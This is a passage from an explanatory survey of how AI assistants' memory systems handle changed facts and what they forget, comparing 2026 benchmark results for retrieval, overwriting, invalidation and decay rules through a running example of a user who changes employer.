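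$$\cos(\text{question}, \text{old}) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2.01}} \approx 0.998 \qquad \cos(\text{question}, \text{new}) = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.52}} \approx 0.918$$

The old note ranks first because its wording is closer to the question's. The new note contains the right answer, but only in passing, which is how people often mention such changes. Rewording the question wouldn't fix this, because the question can't name the employer the assistant is trying to find.

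Software could instead look for contradictions when it saves a note, but similarity is a poor guide there too. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared 98 pairs of statements. Average similarity to the original statement was 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for restatements. Whatever threshold Yadav used, at least a third of the pairs marked as restatements were something else. The sample is small, and Yadav develops a memory system that avoids similarity for this step, but there is a plausible explanation for the result. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters one word of a sentence, while a restatement may alter most of them.

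*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns the old version of a real fact. Its 892 facts, with dates from Wikidata, each changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a country's head of government. Murshed tuned the search methods on 424 facts and reported results on the other 468. Software stored each version as a separate sentence, then searched for the answer to questions such as which team a cyclist currently rides for.

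Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version of a fact first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. This is about chance, since the facts had 2.1 versions on average. For facts with three or more versions, the current version came first only 28.9% of the time.

A simple fix is to take the two most similar statements and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current fact ranked first from 46.4% to 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share reached only 53.3%, because two statements can't include every version.

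### What the reader does with two versions

Murshed then gave the top five statements to two language models, the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4.6. Sorting by date had doubled the retrieval score, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Sorting by date changes the order of the statements but leaves the outdated ones in the prompt. The prompt listed the best match first, so sorting moved the current fact to the top, farthest from the question, and often left an outdated one closer to the question. Qwen tends to answer with whatever comes last. When Murshed reversed the list, Qwen's accuracy with date sorting rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

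Murshed also wrote prompts with chosen combinations of statements, with and without the year beside each one.

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen, no years | Qwen, with years | GLM, no years | GLM, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 92.5% | 59.2% | 93.8% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 97.0% | 63.7% | 97.2% |
| Outdated only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

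StaleBench compares two policies that look up the name in the question and rank that person's statements from newest to oldest. One keeps every version of a fact, and the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives. Both policies returned the same first result for all 468 questions, and it was the current fact 98.9% of the time. Yet Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly when old versions were kept and 98.3% when they were overwritten, a difference of 65.6 points. For GLM the difference was 29.5 points. Only the other four statements in the prompt could have caused these differences, so a benchmark that checks just the top result would rate the two policies as equal.

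When the year was printed beside each statement, the gap between the two policies closed. Qwen scored 98.3% with both policies, and GLM scored 95.7% and 97.2%. The simplest fix for Ana may therefore be to write "March" and "September" beside the two notes.

Overwriting also makes room in the prompt for statements about other people, so the two policies differ in more than the number of outdated statements. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of one obsolete statement. For each of 74 questions, they wrote one prompt with the latest statement and three unrelated ones, and another that replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact. The statements were numbered, and the instructions explained that a higher number replaces a lower one. The swap cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 from 100% to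 44.6%, and that of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

The test probably exaggerates the danger for Ana. Its facts are invented and often contradict general knowledge. For example, the memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then lists Thomas Kyd instead. A model may give the old answer because it learned it in training, but no model learned about Ana's job that way. Poikarayil and colleagues also developed their instructions on the same 74 questions and tested only Qwen models.

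Giving the model more evidence also lowered its score. On a history of 455 statements, the 7-billion-weight model scored 45% when the search returned about four statements and 32% when it returned about 34, although the newest version of the fact was present every time.

Software can do part of the work of choosing which fact is current. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a model first lists candidate facts from the retrieved text, and a fixed rule then picks the current one. On questions about a single changed fact, this scored 10.8 points higher on average than a comparable pipeline that did not separate the two steps. Most of the gain came from making the list, and applying the rule in code added only 2.0 points. The method gave no gain on LongMemEval, a benchmark built on chat histories, so it may help only when facts carry explicit version numbers.

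### When the dates are wrong

A model that uses dates to decide which stored fact is current will follow a wrong date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In one scenario, a current calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B and an old note puts it in Room A. When the note was plainly old, the three larger models never followed it. In the most misleading version of the test, which made the note look newer, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest 63% of the time.

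The larger models did worse here because they read the dates correctly and acted on them. Their errors jumped as soon as the old note's date was one day later than the calendar's. Putting the note under a heading that marked it as a note removed the jump. The same mistake could easily happen to Ana if a nightly process tidied the Norvik note in October and stamped it with October's date.

Software that ignores dates depends on statements arriving in order. Overwriting put the current fact first for 97.2% of StaleBench questions when statements arrived in order, and for 47.2% when Murshed scrambled the order. In a milder test, the old version of a quarter of the facts arrived after the new one, and the score was 72.9%. If Ana forwards an old Norvik payslip in October, a store that always keeps the latest arrival will record her old job as her current one. Overwriting only when the incoming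 date is newer prevented this error entirely, but the score fell to 48.8% when the dates were scrambled.

Databases have long kept two dates for this reason, one for when a fact was true and one for when somebody recorded it. *LEDGER* (2026) applies a limited version of this to agents. A language model proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which ones replace older facts. LEDGER treats a value as true from when someone states it, so if Ana mentions in October that she moved in September, it will date the move to October.

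### Recognising two statements of one fact

Before software can overwrite or invalidate the Norvik note, it has to recognise that the Lindholm note is also about Ana's current job. StaleBench makes this step harder by shortening names in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". Murshed combined overwriting with several ways to match statements and measured how often the search then ranked the current fact first.

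| How software matched the statements | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match on the full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Fuzzy match on spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of every person's short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| GLM-4.6 as judge | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Perfect matching, from the answer key | 97.9% | 82.7% |

The language model did poorly even though the matching fact was usually among its four candidates (97.0% of the time with full names). Its usual error was to treat two versions of one fact as separate facts. The comparison favours the simpler methods because they had a list of names to match against, and Murshed tried only one model with one prompt.

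Even perfect matching did worse with short names, because a question about Marcelo Ebrard no longer resembles a stored sentence about "Ebrard". Matching the name in the question as well as in the stored statements recovered much of the loss, raising the fuzzy method from 71.4% to 83.1% and the list of short forms from 77.6% to 91.2%. Real nicknames are harder to match and require a list, because spelling can't connect a name like "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

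The StaleBench test facts concern 467 different subjects, so a name is almost enough to identify a fact. But nearly every note in Ana's store is about her, so the software has to work out that "employer", "job" and "shifts at" describe the same attribute.

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) ran into this problem with their system P-Mem, which files each fact under a subject and an attribute. On a stream of invented facts with 239 distinct attributes, its language model created 346 entries. They reduced the duplication by comparing attribute names, first by embedding and then by asking a model whether the two names meant the same thing. The problem was much worse with ordinary conversation. A larger model extracted 20,141 facts from the chat histories in LongMemEval and filed them under 18,050 entries, so hardly any new fact went under the same entry as the one it should have replaced.

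A system can match the right attribute and still make the wrong change. *REAL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates attributes that have one value at a time, such as the city a person lives in, from those that can have several, such as favourite foods. A new value ends the old one only in the first group. When an attribute's kind is unknown, *REAL*'s system keeps both values. People usually have one employer at a time, but if Ana keeps a Saturday shift at Norvik, she has two, and ending the old value would be a mistake.

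### Four memory systems on the same facts

Murshed also tested three memory systems that developers use, and a research method called ERASE, on 150 of the StaleBench facts. Each system stored 329 statements in its own way. The 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 then answered questions from the five memories that each system returned, without dates. The model named in the table edited the memories.

| System | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
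|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, release 2.0.11 (Qwen) | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 (Qwen) | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, default search (Qwen) | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first (Qwen) | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem (Qwen) | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE (Qwen) | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | 98.0% | 81.3% |
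| Fuzzy name matching, no model | 100% | 92.0% |

The older Mem0 release chooses whether to add, update or delete memories. Release 2.0.11, the current one when Murshed tested it, only adds memories by default. It split the 329 statements into 857 memories and updated none. The older release made 149 updates, but for 84 of the 150 questions it returned a memory marked as updated whose text still gave the old value. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, the updates did rewrite the text.

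Mem0 may do better with Ana's remarks about herself than with statements about cyclists and politicians, because its standard instructions ask the model for facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed this literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, so Murshed had to change the instructions before testing the model.

Graphiti, the open-source engine behind a product called Zep, marks an old fact as invalid instead of deleting it. In a test, it did this for 157 of 179 changes. But Graphiti's default search ignores the marks, and it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Ranking valid facts first raised answer accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3% without changing the stored facts. Graphiti has a filter for this, but developers must turn it on.

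LangChain's LangMem updates memories in place. With the stronger GLM-4.6, it merged the statements into career histories, and the reader's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 61.3%. GLM-4.6 also added teams from its own knowledge, including some from after 2020, when the benchmark's answers stop. A career history of Ana would be useful if it came only from what she said, but a model that fills gaps from other sources could add a job she never mentioned.

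ERASE takes the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. With Qwen, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. In Ana's store, this kind of error would be deleting the record of her peanut allergy because of news about Lindholm. The search could no longer find any version of 13.3% of the facts with Qwen, compared with 1.3% with GLM-4.6, where ERASE had the best result of the four systems. ERASE can still edit only the facts its search finds, so it missed many outdated ones when a new statement used a short name.

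These scores come from 150 facts, template sentences and one fairly small reader model, so a gap of a few points means little. A single software release can also change the result, as it did for Mem0. Stronger readers would choose better between two versions of a fact, but they can't recover a fact that the notes have lost. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 92% correctly with the full history in its prompt and 77% when it had to rely on its own size-limited notes.

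### Conclusions that rest on an old fact

An assistant also stores conclusions, which can remain in memory after the facts behind them change. It might have concluded from Ana's job at Norvik that she must leave home at 8:20. Correcting her employer does not update that time unless the software has recorded that the time depends on the employer.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated conclusions affect a simulated supply-chain assistant. The assistant received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions based on them. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. On 462 questions asked after a correction, the assistant answered 90.7% correctly when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when it was removed. Replacing the outdated conclusion with an unrelated one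 of the same length gave 99.1%, so the drop in accuracy came from the conclusion's content, not its length.

The loss was larger on a public benchmark whose questions chain several facts together. On the 38 questions where an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.1% without the stored answer and 55.3% with it. A DeepSeek model's score fell from 97.4% to 76.3%. Both models are much newer than the readers in StaleBench, so better models have not solved the problem. On the 24 questions where the stored answer was still right, including it made almost no difference to scores.

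The safe repair is to rederive every conclusion that depended on the corrected fact, but much of that work is unnecessary. In the supply-chain test with the DeepSeek model, only 682 of 2,630 affected conclusions had become wrong. Suppose the assistant concluded that Ana's lunch orders must be nut-free, both because of her allergy and because Norvik's office bans nuts. Either reason is enough, so the conclusion still holds after her move.

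Chae and colleagues therefore had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but 95% to 100% of those that needed repair, compared with about two-thirds for the same number of random links. But recording the links with DeepSeek took about 100,000 tokens per simulated run and saved at most about 2,500 tokens of repair, so on short tasks recomputing everything would use fewer tokens. The corrections also came at fixed times, so the assistant did not have to notice errors itself.

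Sometimes no link connects a new statement to the old memory it affects. "I start at Lindholm on Monday" doesn't mention nine o'clock, but it makes the note about Ana's nine o'clock start doubtful. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a new statement makes an old memory false without referring to it. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2% on its 400 scenarios.

### Overwriting, marking as invalid, or keeping everything

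Once the software has matched the two notes about Ana's job, it can treat the old one in three ways.

| Treatment of the Norvik note | "Where does Ana work?" | "Where did Ana work in March?" | If the update was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite it | The reader sees only Lindholm | No answer in the store | Norvik is gone |
| Mark it invalid and keep it | The reader sees only Lindholm, if the search obeys the mark | The store has the answer | Software can restore Norvik, if it has a command for that |
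| Keep both as equals | The reader has to choose | The store has the answer, if the notes have dates | Norvik is still there |

With good matching, overwriting old facts and marking them as invalid both put the current fact first for 97.2% of the questions in StaleBench. Marking kept 995 statements instead of 467, but the extra storage is negligible for a few hundred short notes about Ana.

When the matching is poor, overwriting a fact does more lasting harm than marking it as invalid. With embedding similarity as the matcher, 73 of 995 incoming statements overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store. Marking the wrong fact as invalid also hurts, and this method scored slightly lower than overwriting in that test (82.1% against 85.9%). But the wrongly marked statement stays in the store and can be recovered.

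Qin and Lu tested whether memory systems could recover from a wrong update. In 140 cases, a wrong update replaced a correct value, and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original value. P-Mem, which links each value to the one it replaced, restored the original in every case, but in none when that history was switched off. Graphiti kept the old value but also never restored it, because it has no operation that makes an invalid fact valid again.

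Storing every message and having the model pick out the current value when it answers works while facts seldom change. When an object's location had changed once, a small Qwen3 model reading the raw messages answered every question correctly. It scored 72.9% after two changes, 42.9% after four and 25.0% after eight. P-Mem, which determined the current value as each message arrived, stayed at 100%. The raw messages nearly always contained the right answer, and when Qin and Lu sorted them, the same model scored 94.3% after eight changes. It scored 64.3% when the messages were numbered but not sorted.

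These messages stated the change in a form that P-Mem could file easily. On the LongMemEval chat histories, the reader was 52.6% accurate when it answered from P-Mem values filed by a small model, compared with 69.2% when it saw the retrieved messages themselves. The small model missed changes that people mentioned in passing, as Ana might.

Even when a store keeps a fact's history, how it presents that history can affect the answering model's accuracy. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared two ways of showing past values. The model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the history was written into the note as prose, but 72 when each version was a separate dated record, because the old records put outdated values in front of it. For Ana, this favours one line saying that she worked at Norvik from March and moved to Lindholm in September.

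All three treatments assume that the newest statement is right. If Ana's calendar lists Norvik and her message mentions Lindholm, the software may have no good reason to prefer either. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a set of fixed rules that can leave such conflicts unresolved. Compared with always keeping the last statement, the rules cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but they also decided fewer cases. P-Mem can hold both values as contested until more evidence arrives. In Qin and Lu's scripted conflicts, it then answered correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a reader with the raw messages. An assistant that can talk to Ana could also ask her which is right.

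## Deciding which memories to strengthen and which to drop

Asking Ana can settle a conflict between two notes, but most notes about her never conflict. By December the assistant has notes saying that she is allergic to peanuts, that she prefers early trains, that Norvik's side door had a code, and that she jokes about the soup in the hospital canteen. The software still has to decide which notes to show the reader and whether to delete any.

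### What a full store costs

Short notes take up almost no disk space, and software can search them quickly. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) timed a scan of a million stored records at about four milliseconds.

Space in the prompt is limited. When a search returns five notes, each irrelevant one takes the place of a note that might have helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this functional forgetting, in which a record remains in the store but ranks too low for the search to return it. The assistant could fail to retrieve the note about Ana's allergy this way.

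*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) measured this crowding with a GPT-5 mini agent that does simulated household tasks. The agent saved a summary of each task and, before starting a new one, retrieved the five most similar summaries. Reddy then followed every real summary with three invented failures at the same task. In a store that kept everything, the share of retrieved summaries that were relevant successes fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the invented failures described the same tasks and so had embeddings close to the query.

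A store that kept only the 50 newest records did worse, with its share falling from 15.8% to 3.8%, because it discarded records regardless of quality. Another 50-record store scored each record on features such as whether the task had succeeded and how much the record duplicated others. Its share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%.

The noise had little effect on task completion. The agent completed 95 of 100 tasks with the unlimited store, 97 with the scored one and 88 with no memory, and the gap between the first two is too small to be meaningful. Reddy also made the noise from failures, which the scoring was designed to catch.

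### Recency, importance and relevance

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes simulated people controlled by a language model. Each has a complete log of its observations, and software scores every entry to choose which ones the model reads:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency falls exponentially with time. Importance is the language model's rating of the entry from 1 to 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The software rescales each score so that the highest entry gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

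Suppose Ana asks the assistant to order lunch for Friday, and the store holds three notes with these invented values:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana jokes about the canteen soup | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ana is allergic to peanuts | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ana works at Lindholm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The model gave the allergy the highest importance, but importance can add only one point, and a recent joke about food scores enough on other measures to make up the difference. An engineer could raise the weight on importance, but then the allergy would also turn up when Ana asks for a letter to her HR department.

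This rule only ranks notes for reading, so a low score today does no lasting harm. Deletion is harder because, as *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) points out, the software must choose what to delete before the question arrives. It therefore can't use relevance to the question, the most useful of the three signals.

### The forgetting curve

*MemoryBank* (2023) takes its rule for forgetting from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how fast people forget what they have learned:

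$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is the retention score, $t$ is the time since the agent stored or last recalled the memory, and $S$ is its strength. According to *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), $S$ starts at 1, and each recall raises it by 1 and resets $t$ to zero.

If $S$ is measured in days, a note the agent never recalls has a score of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, after three days. If the agent recalls it on day one, $S$ rises from 1 to 2 and $t$ resets to 0. On day three, $t$ is 2 and the score is $e^{-2/2}$, or 0.37.

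Suppose the software deletes everything that scores below 0.1. Ana mentions her allergy on 15 April and doesn't bring it up again, so the software deletes the note on the third day. Her joke about the soup comes up on ten days in a row, which raises its $S$ to 11. Ten days after the last telling, the joke still scores 0.40.

A higher starting strength slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. With $S$ starting at 100 days, the allergy would score only 0.09 on 15 December, 244 days after Ana mentioned it. With the original starting value, the agent would have to recall the allergy 105 times in April for the note to last until 15 December.

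The rule also reinforces itself, because each recall makes a note less likely to be dropped, and the agent can only recall notes that are still in the store. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts the rule for an AI companion and raises $S$ whenever the search retrieves a memory. A search for Friday's lunch that returned five notes would strengthen all five, including any that the reader ignored.

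There is little evidence that the rule helps. *MemoryBank* calls it exploratory and highly simplified. Tests of the edge-device companion didn't simulate the passage of time, so its scores don't reflect any forgetting.

Other systems adjust the curve. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that halves the importance rating of each unconsolidated record about every 29 days. At that rate, a rating of 10 in April would be 0.03 by December. The system also shortens records in stages before deleting them, from the full text to a summary, then a gist, then a marker showing only that a memory existed. That helps with long records, but "Ana is allergic to peanuts" can't be shortened without losing essential information.

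*Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses the user's reaction. A memory gains weight when the user approves of an answer based on it, loses weight when the user rejects the answer, and otherwise decays as usual. This would weaken the Norvik note as soon as Ana objected to a letter based on it. But she is unlikely to comment on a lunch order that contains no peanuts, so the note about peanuts would keep decaying.

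### How often a note is used and how much it matters

Counting recalls estimates how often a fact comes up. The value of keeping it also depends on the harm done when it is missing:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{needed}) \times \text{cost of not having it}$$

Suppose the joke is useful in one conversation in five and the allergy in one in fifty, while forgetting the joke does 1 unit of harm and forgetting the allergy does 1,000. Multiplying frequency by harm gives the joke a value of 0.2 and the allergy a value of 20. Ranking them by number of recalls would put the joke far ahead, because it ignores the harm of forgetting.

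Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, use an allergy as their example of an old but important fact. They try to estimate a memory's value with a weighted sum of seven features, including emotional intensity, relevance to the user, reliability and past use. A search program tries different weights and keeps those that save the most evidence.

Chen and Cheng tested the software on 479 of LongMemEval's chat histories. The software could keep 30% of the messages in each history and had no access to the question that would be asked later. Chen and Cheng then counted how many of the messages needed to answer that question were kept.

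| Rule for choosing what to keep | Needed messages kept |
|---|---|
| Learned weights | 77.0% |
| Equal weights | 65.7% |
| Relevance to the user only | 51.8% |
| Most recent first | 36.8% |
| Relevance to the session's topic only | 28.6% |

Choosing memories at random would keep about 30%. When the software had the question in advance, choosing them only by similarity to the question kept 97.9%. A test that reveals the question therefore measures how well the software searches, and makes almost any similarity-based rule look like a good way to decide what to forget.

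The test counts every needed message equally, so a rule that saved Ana's favourite colour and lost her allergy would score the same as one that did the opposite. Chen and Cheng set past use and two other features to zero throughout, so they didn't test whether counting recalls helps. They also didn't run a model to answer the questions.

They also propose a complete formula for forgetting, which the experiment didn't use. The software drops the records with the highest scores first:

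$$\text{forget}(m) = \frac{(\Delta t)^{0.7}}{(1+r)\,(1+\beta V(m))}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the record's age in days, $r$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved it, $V$ is its learned value and $\beta$ sets how strongly value protects it. Before the value term is applied, a 244-day-old allergy note that the agent has never retrieved scores about 47, while a joke from yesterday that it has retrieved ten times scores about 0.09. The value term would have to shrink the allergy note's score more than 500 times as much as the joke's for the agent to drop the joke first, so age and use could still outweigh value.

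*Learning What Not to Forget* tested a learned rule on complete tasks. Its scorer estimates how likely each piece of history is to matter, using features that take little compute, and keeps the highest-scoring pieces word for word. Agents using it reached 93% of the success rate they had with their entire history, a good result for a small store.

### Waiting for a subject to come up again

Repetition can also determine which messages are worth processing with a language model, as in *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The system stores every exchange between user and assistant in full, with an embedding. For each new exchange, it looks for earlier ones with a cosine similarity above a threshold. A language model processes the group only if there are enough matches, first summarizing it and then extracting any facts the summary left out.

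Dai and colleagues required five exchanges at a similarity of 0.7 for casual conversation, and four at 0.6 for longer, task-based chats. So the sixth time Ana joked about the soup, a model would write a summary and perhaps record a fact about her sense of humour, but her single mention of the allergy would remain an unprocessed message.

This saves a lot of computation. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations about daily life, RecMem used about 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 1.52 million for Mem0, which calls a model on every exchange. RecMem also answered 81.1% of questions correctly, compared with 62.9% for Mem0. The model scored 84.2% when given the whole conversation, but these conversations average only 16,000 tokens. On LongMemEval, with histories of about 115,000 tokens, RecMem scored 76.8%, compared with 66.2% for the full history.

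Dai and colleagues warn that recurrence may miss rare but critical information, such as a safety instruction that someone gives once. The system never deletes the raw messages, so it can still find such information there. When Dai and colleagues removed the raw messages from the search, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 81.1% to 51.9%. Removing the extracted facts instead lowered it to 70.6%, and removing the summaries lowered it to 79.9%.

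RecMem could therefore still find Ana's allergy in December, but the allergy would be at a disadvantage. By default, the reader receives ten raw exchanges, five summaries and ten facts. The allergy can appear only among the raw exchanges, while the joke can appear in all three groups.

### Dropping what new evidence contradicts

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, doesn't use age or frequency of recall to retire a memory. It looks at whether later evidence supports or contradicts it. Each record has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim about that subject. "Ana's employer" could be a key and "Norvik" its value. The record also has a support count $s$ and a conflict count $f$. New evidence with the same key adds one to $s$ if it agrees with the value and one to $f$ if it doesn't. The system then estimates how likely the record is to be right:

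$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior. With no evidence, $q$ is 0.5. After three supports it is 0.8, and after three supports and three conflicts it is back at 0.5.

The software revokes a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes for that key. A revoked record moves to an archive, where people can inspect it but ordinary searches don't return it. The software proposes a new value only after three supporting observations, and the value needs a $q$ of at least 0.6 to become active. An old value can come back if the evidence favours it again.

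The second condition matters most for well-established records. If 20 observations have supported a record, $q$ won't fall below 0.3 until 49 have contradicted it. If the software checks the last three outcomes, two contradictions are enough, because one success in three is 0.33.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated streams of 160 tasks each, in which the agent had to choose a tool for each kind of task. Partway through each stream, there was a full reversal for 40 tasks, when the tool that had worked stopped working and another became correct. Nobody told the agent about the change. The table shows the success rate during the reversal, first with correct keys and then with 20% of them wrong.

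| Memory | Correct keys | 20% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| Latest successful value for each key | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.613 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.777 |

Storing the latest value failed because this version recorded only successes. After the reversal the old tool stopped succeeding, so there was seldom a new success to replace the stored value. TEPA scored 0.950 with its revocation step and 0.211 without it, so revocation accounts for nearly all of its advantage. The full version failed two of 40 tasks on average, mostly just after the change, before enough contradictory evidence had arrived.

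The results were almost identical when the tasks used real files and programs, at 0.203 for append-only memory, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA. But in both tests a deterministic program carried out the tasks instead of a language model, to avoid random variation. The tests therefore show that the bookkeeping works, but they provide little evidence of how a model would behave with the same records in its prompt.

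Zhou and colleagues also supplied the system's keys, which they built from the task type, subject area and kind of input. Real conversation doesn't come with these labels, which is why P-Mem seldom filed a new fact under the same entry as the old one. The 20% column may be closer to what Ana could expect, and even that may be too optimistic.

TEPA did worse on harder questions. On a benchmark that states each fact and its replacement outright, it answered 89.0% correctly, the same as a plain cache of the latest values. On questions that require chaining several facts, it scored 4.0%, below the 8.0% of append-only memory. With a history of about 262,000 tokens, it got none right, while append-only memory scored 35.0%.

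The counting rule suits facts that an agent learns by trial, such as which tool works, better than it suits Ana's job. Her message about Lindholm counts as one conflict with Norvik and one support for Lindholm, which is too little under the default thresholds to revoke the first or activate the second. The allergy note is safe because nobody contradicts it. The Norvik door code is safe for the same reason, so a store that used only this rule would still fill up with true but useless notes.

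### When memory is worse than none

In the reversal, an agent with append-only memory did worse than one with no memory at all. Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for this. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the search returns an outdated record, $\eta$ the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ the improvement over no memory that the still-current records provide. Memory does net harm when

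$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

Suppose the search returns an outdated record for 80% of requests and the agent follows it half the time, causing errors in 40% of requests. If up-to-date records help in 25% of requests, the agent would do 15 percentage points better with its memory switched off.

Revocation reduces $\xi$, and printing dates beside the notes, which helped the readers in the previous section, reduces $\eta$. Better models should also have a lower $\eta$, so the 0.210 figure may not apply to an assistant running on a 2026 model.

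The benefit $b$ depends on how well the agent manages without memory. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a user whose preferences changed and who gave fresh feedback during the session. After a full reversal, append-only memory scored 0.138, while an agent without memory scored 0.837 because it had no old profile and followed the feedback. A version of TEPA that tests new records before using them scored 0.872. Over the whole stream, this version was statistically indistinguishable from no memory, so even well-managed memory did little more than avoid harm in this test. An assistant with no record of Ana's employer could ask her, while one with an outdated record would write "Norvik".

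### Agents that copy their own past work

Some agents store complete examples of earlier tasks and use them as guides for new ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicts a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. When a new task resembled a stored one, all three tended to produce an output similar to the stored output, a tendency Xiong and colleagues call experience following.

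They compared four ways of adding to the memory, all starting from the same 100 or 180 examples. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

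Agents that stored every result did worse than agents that learned nothing. An error in a stored example leads to a similar error in the next task, which the agent then stores as another example. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the correct path in place of each stored one. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or stored whatever a model approved, but closed when it stored only good results.

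Researchers tested two rules for deleting records. One removes records that the agent has seldom retrieved in a given period. The other removes records it has retrieved several times with poor results on average. A "reliable judge" compares each result with the right answer. They also combined the two rules, and the size of the remaining store suggests that meeting either condition was enough for deletion.

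| Records deleted | Health records, reliable judge | Health records, model as judge | Network attacks, reliable judge | Network attacks, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 31.4% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Seldom retrieved | 39.0% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Poor results when used | 42.7% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Either | 42.9% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely used records changed accuracy by less than two points and shrank the health-records store from 1,012 examples to 302. Deletion does little harm when the store holds hundreds of similar examples that can replace the lost one, but nothing similar can replace the record of Ana's allergy. The rule based on results would keep it, since that rule applies only to records the agent has used several times.

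Deleting memories based on their results improved accuracy only when the judge was reliable. With a model as judge, the network agent's accuracy fell by more than seven points. Deployed agents usually have no answer key, so the results with a model as judge are more realistic. However, that judge was GPT-4o mini, which is weak by 2026 standards, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

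Xiong and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. Reddy's experiments partly test the same question and suggest the opposite. Without the invented failures, the household agent completed an average of 97.5 tasks in 100 when it stored everything and 86 with no memory. When its store was limited to 50 records, it completed 96 to 97.5, depending on the rule.

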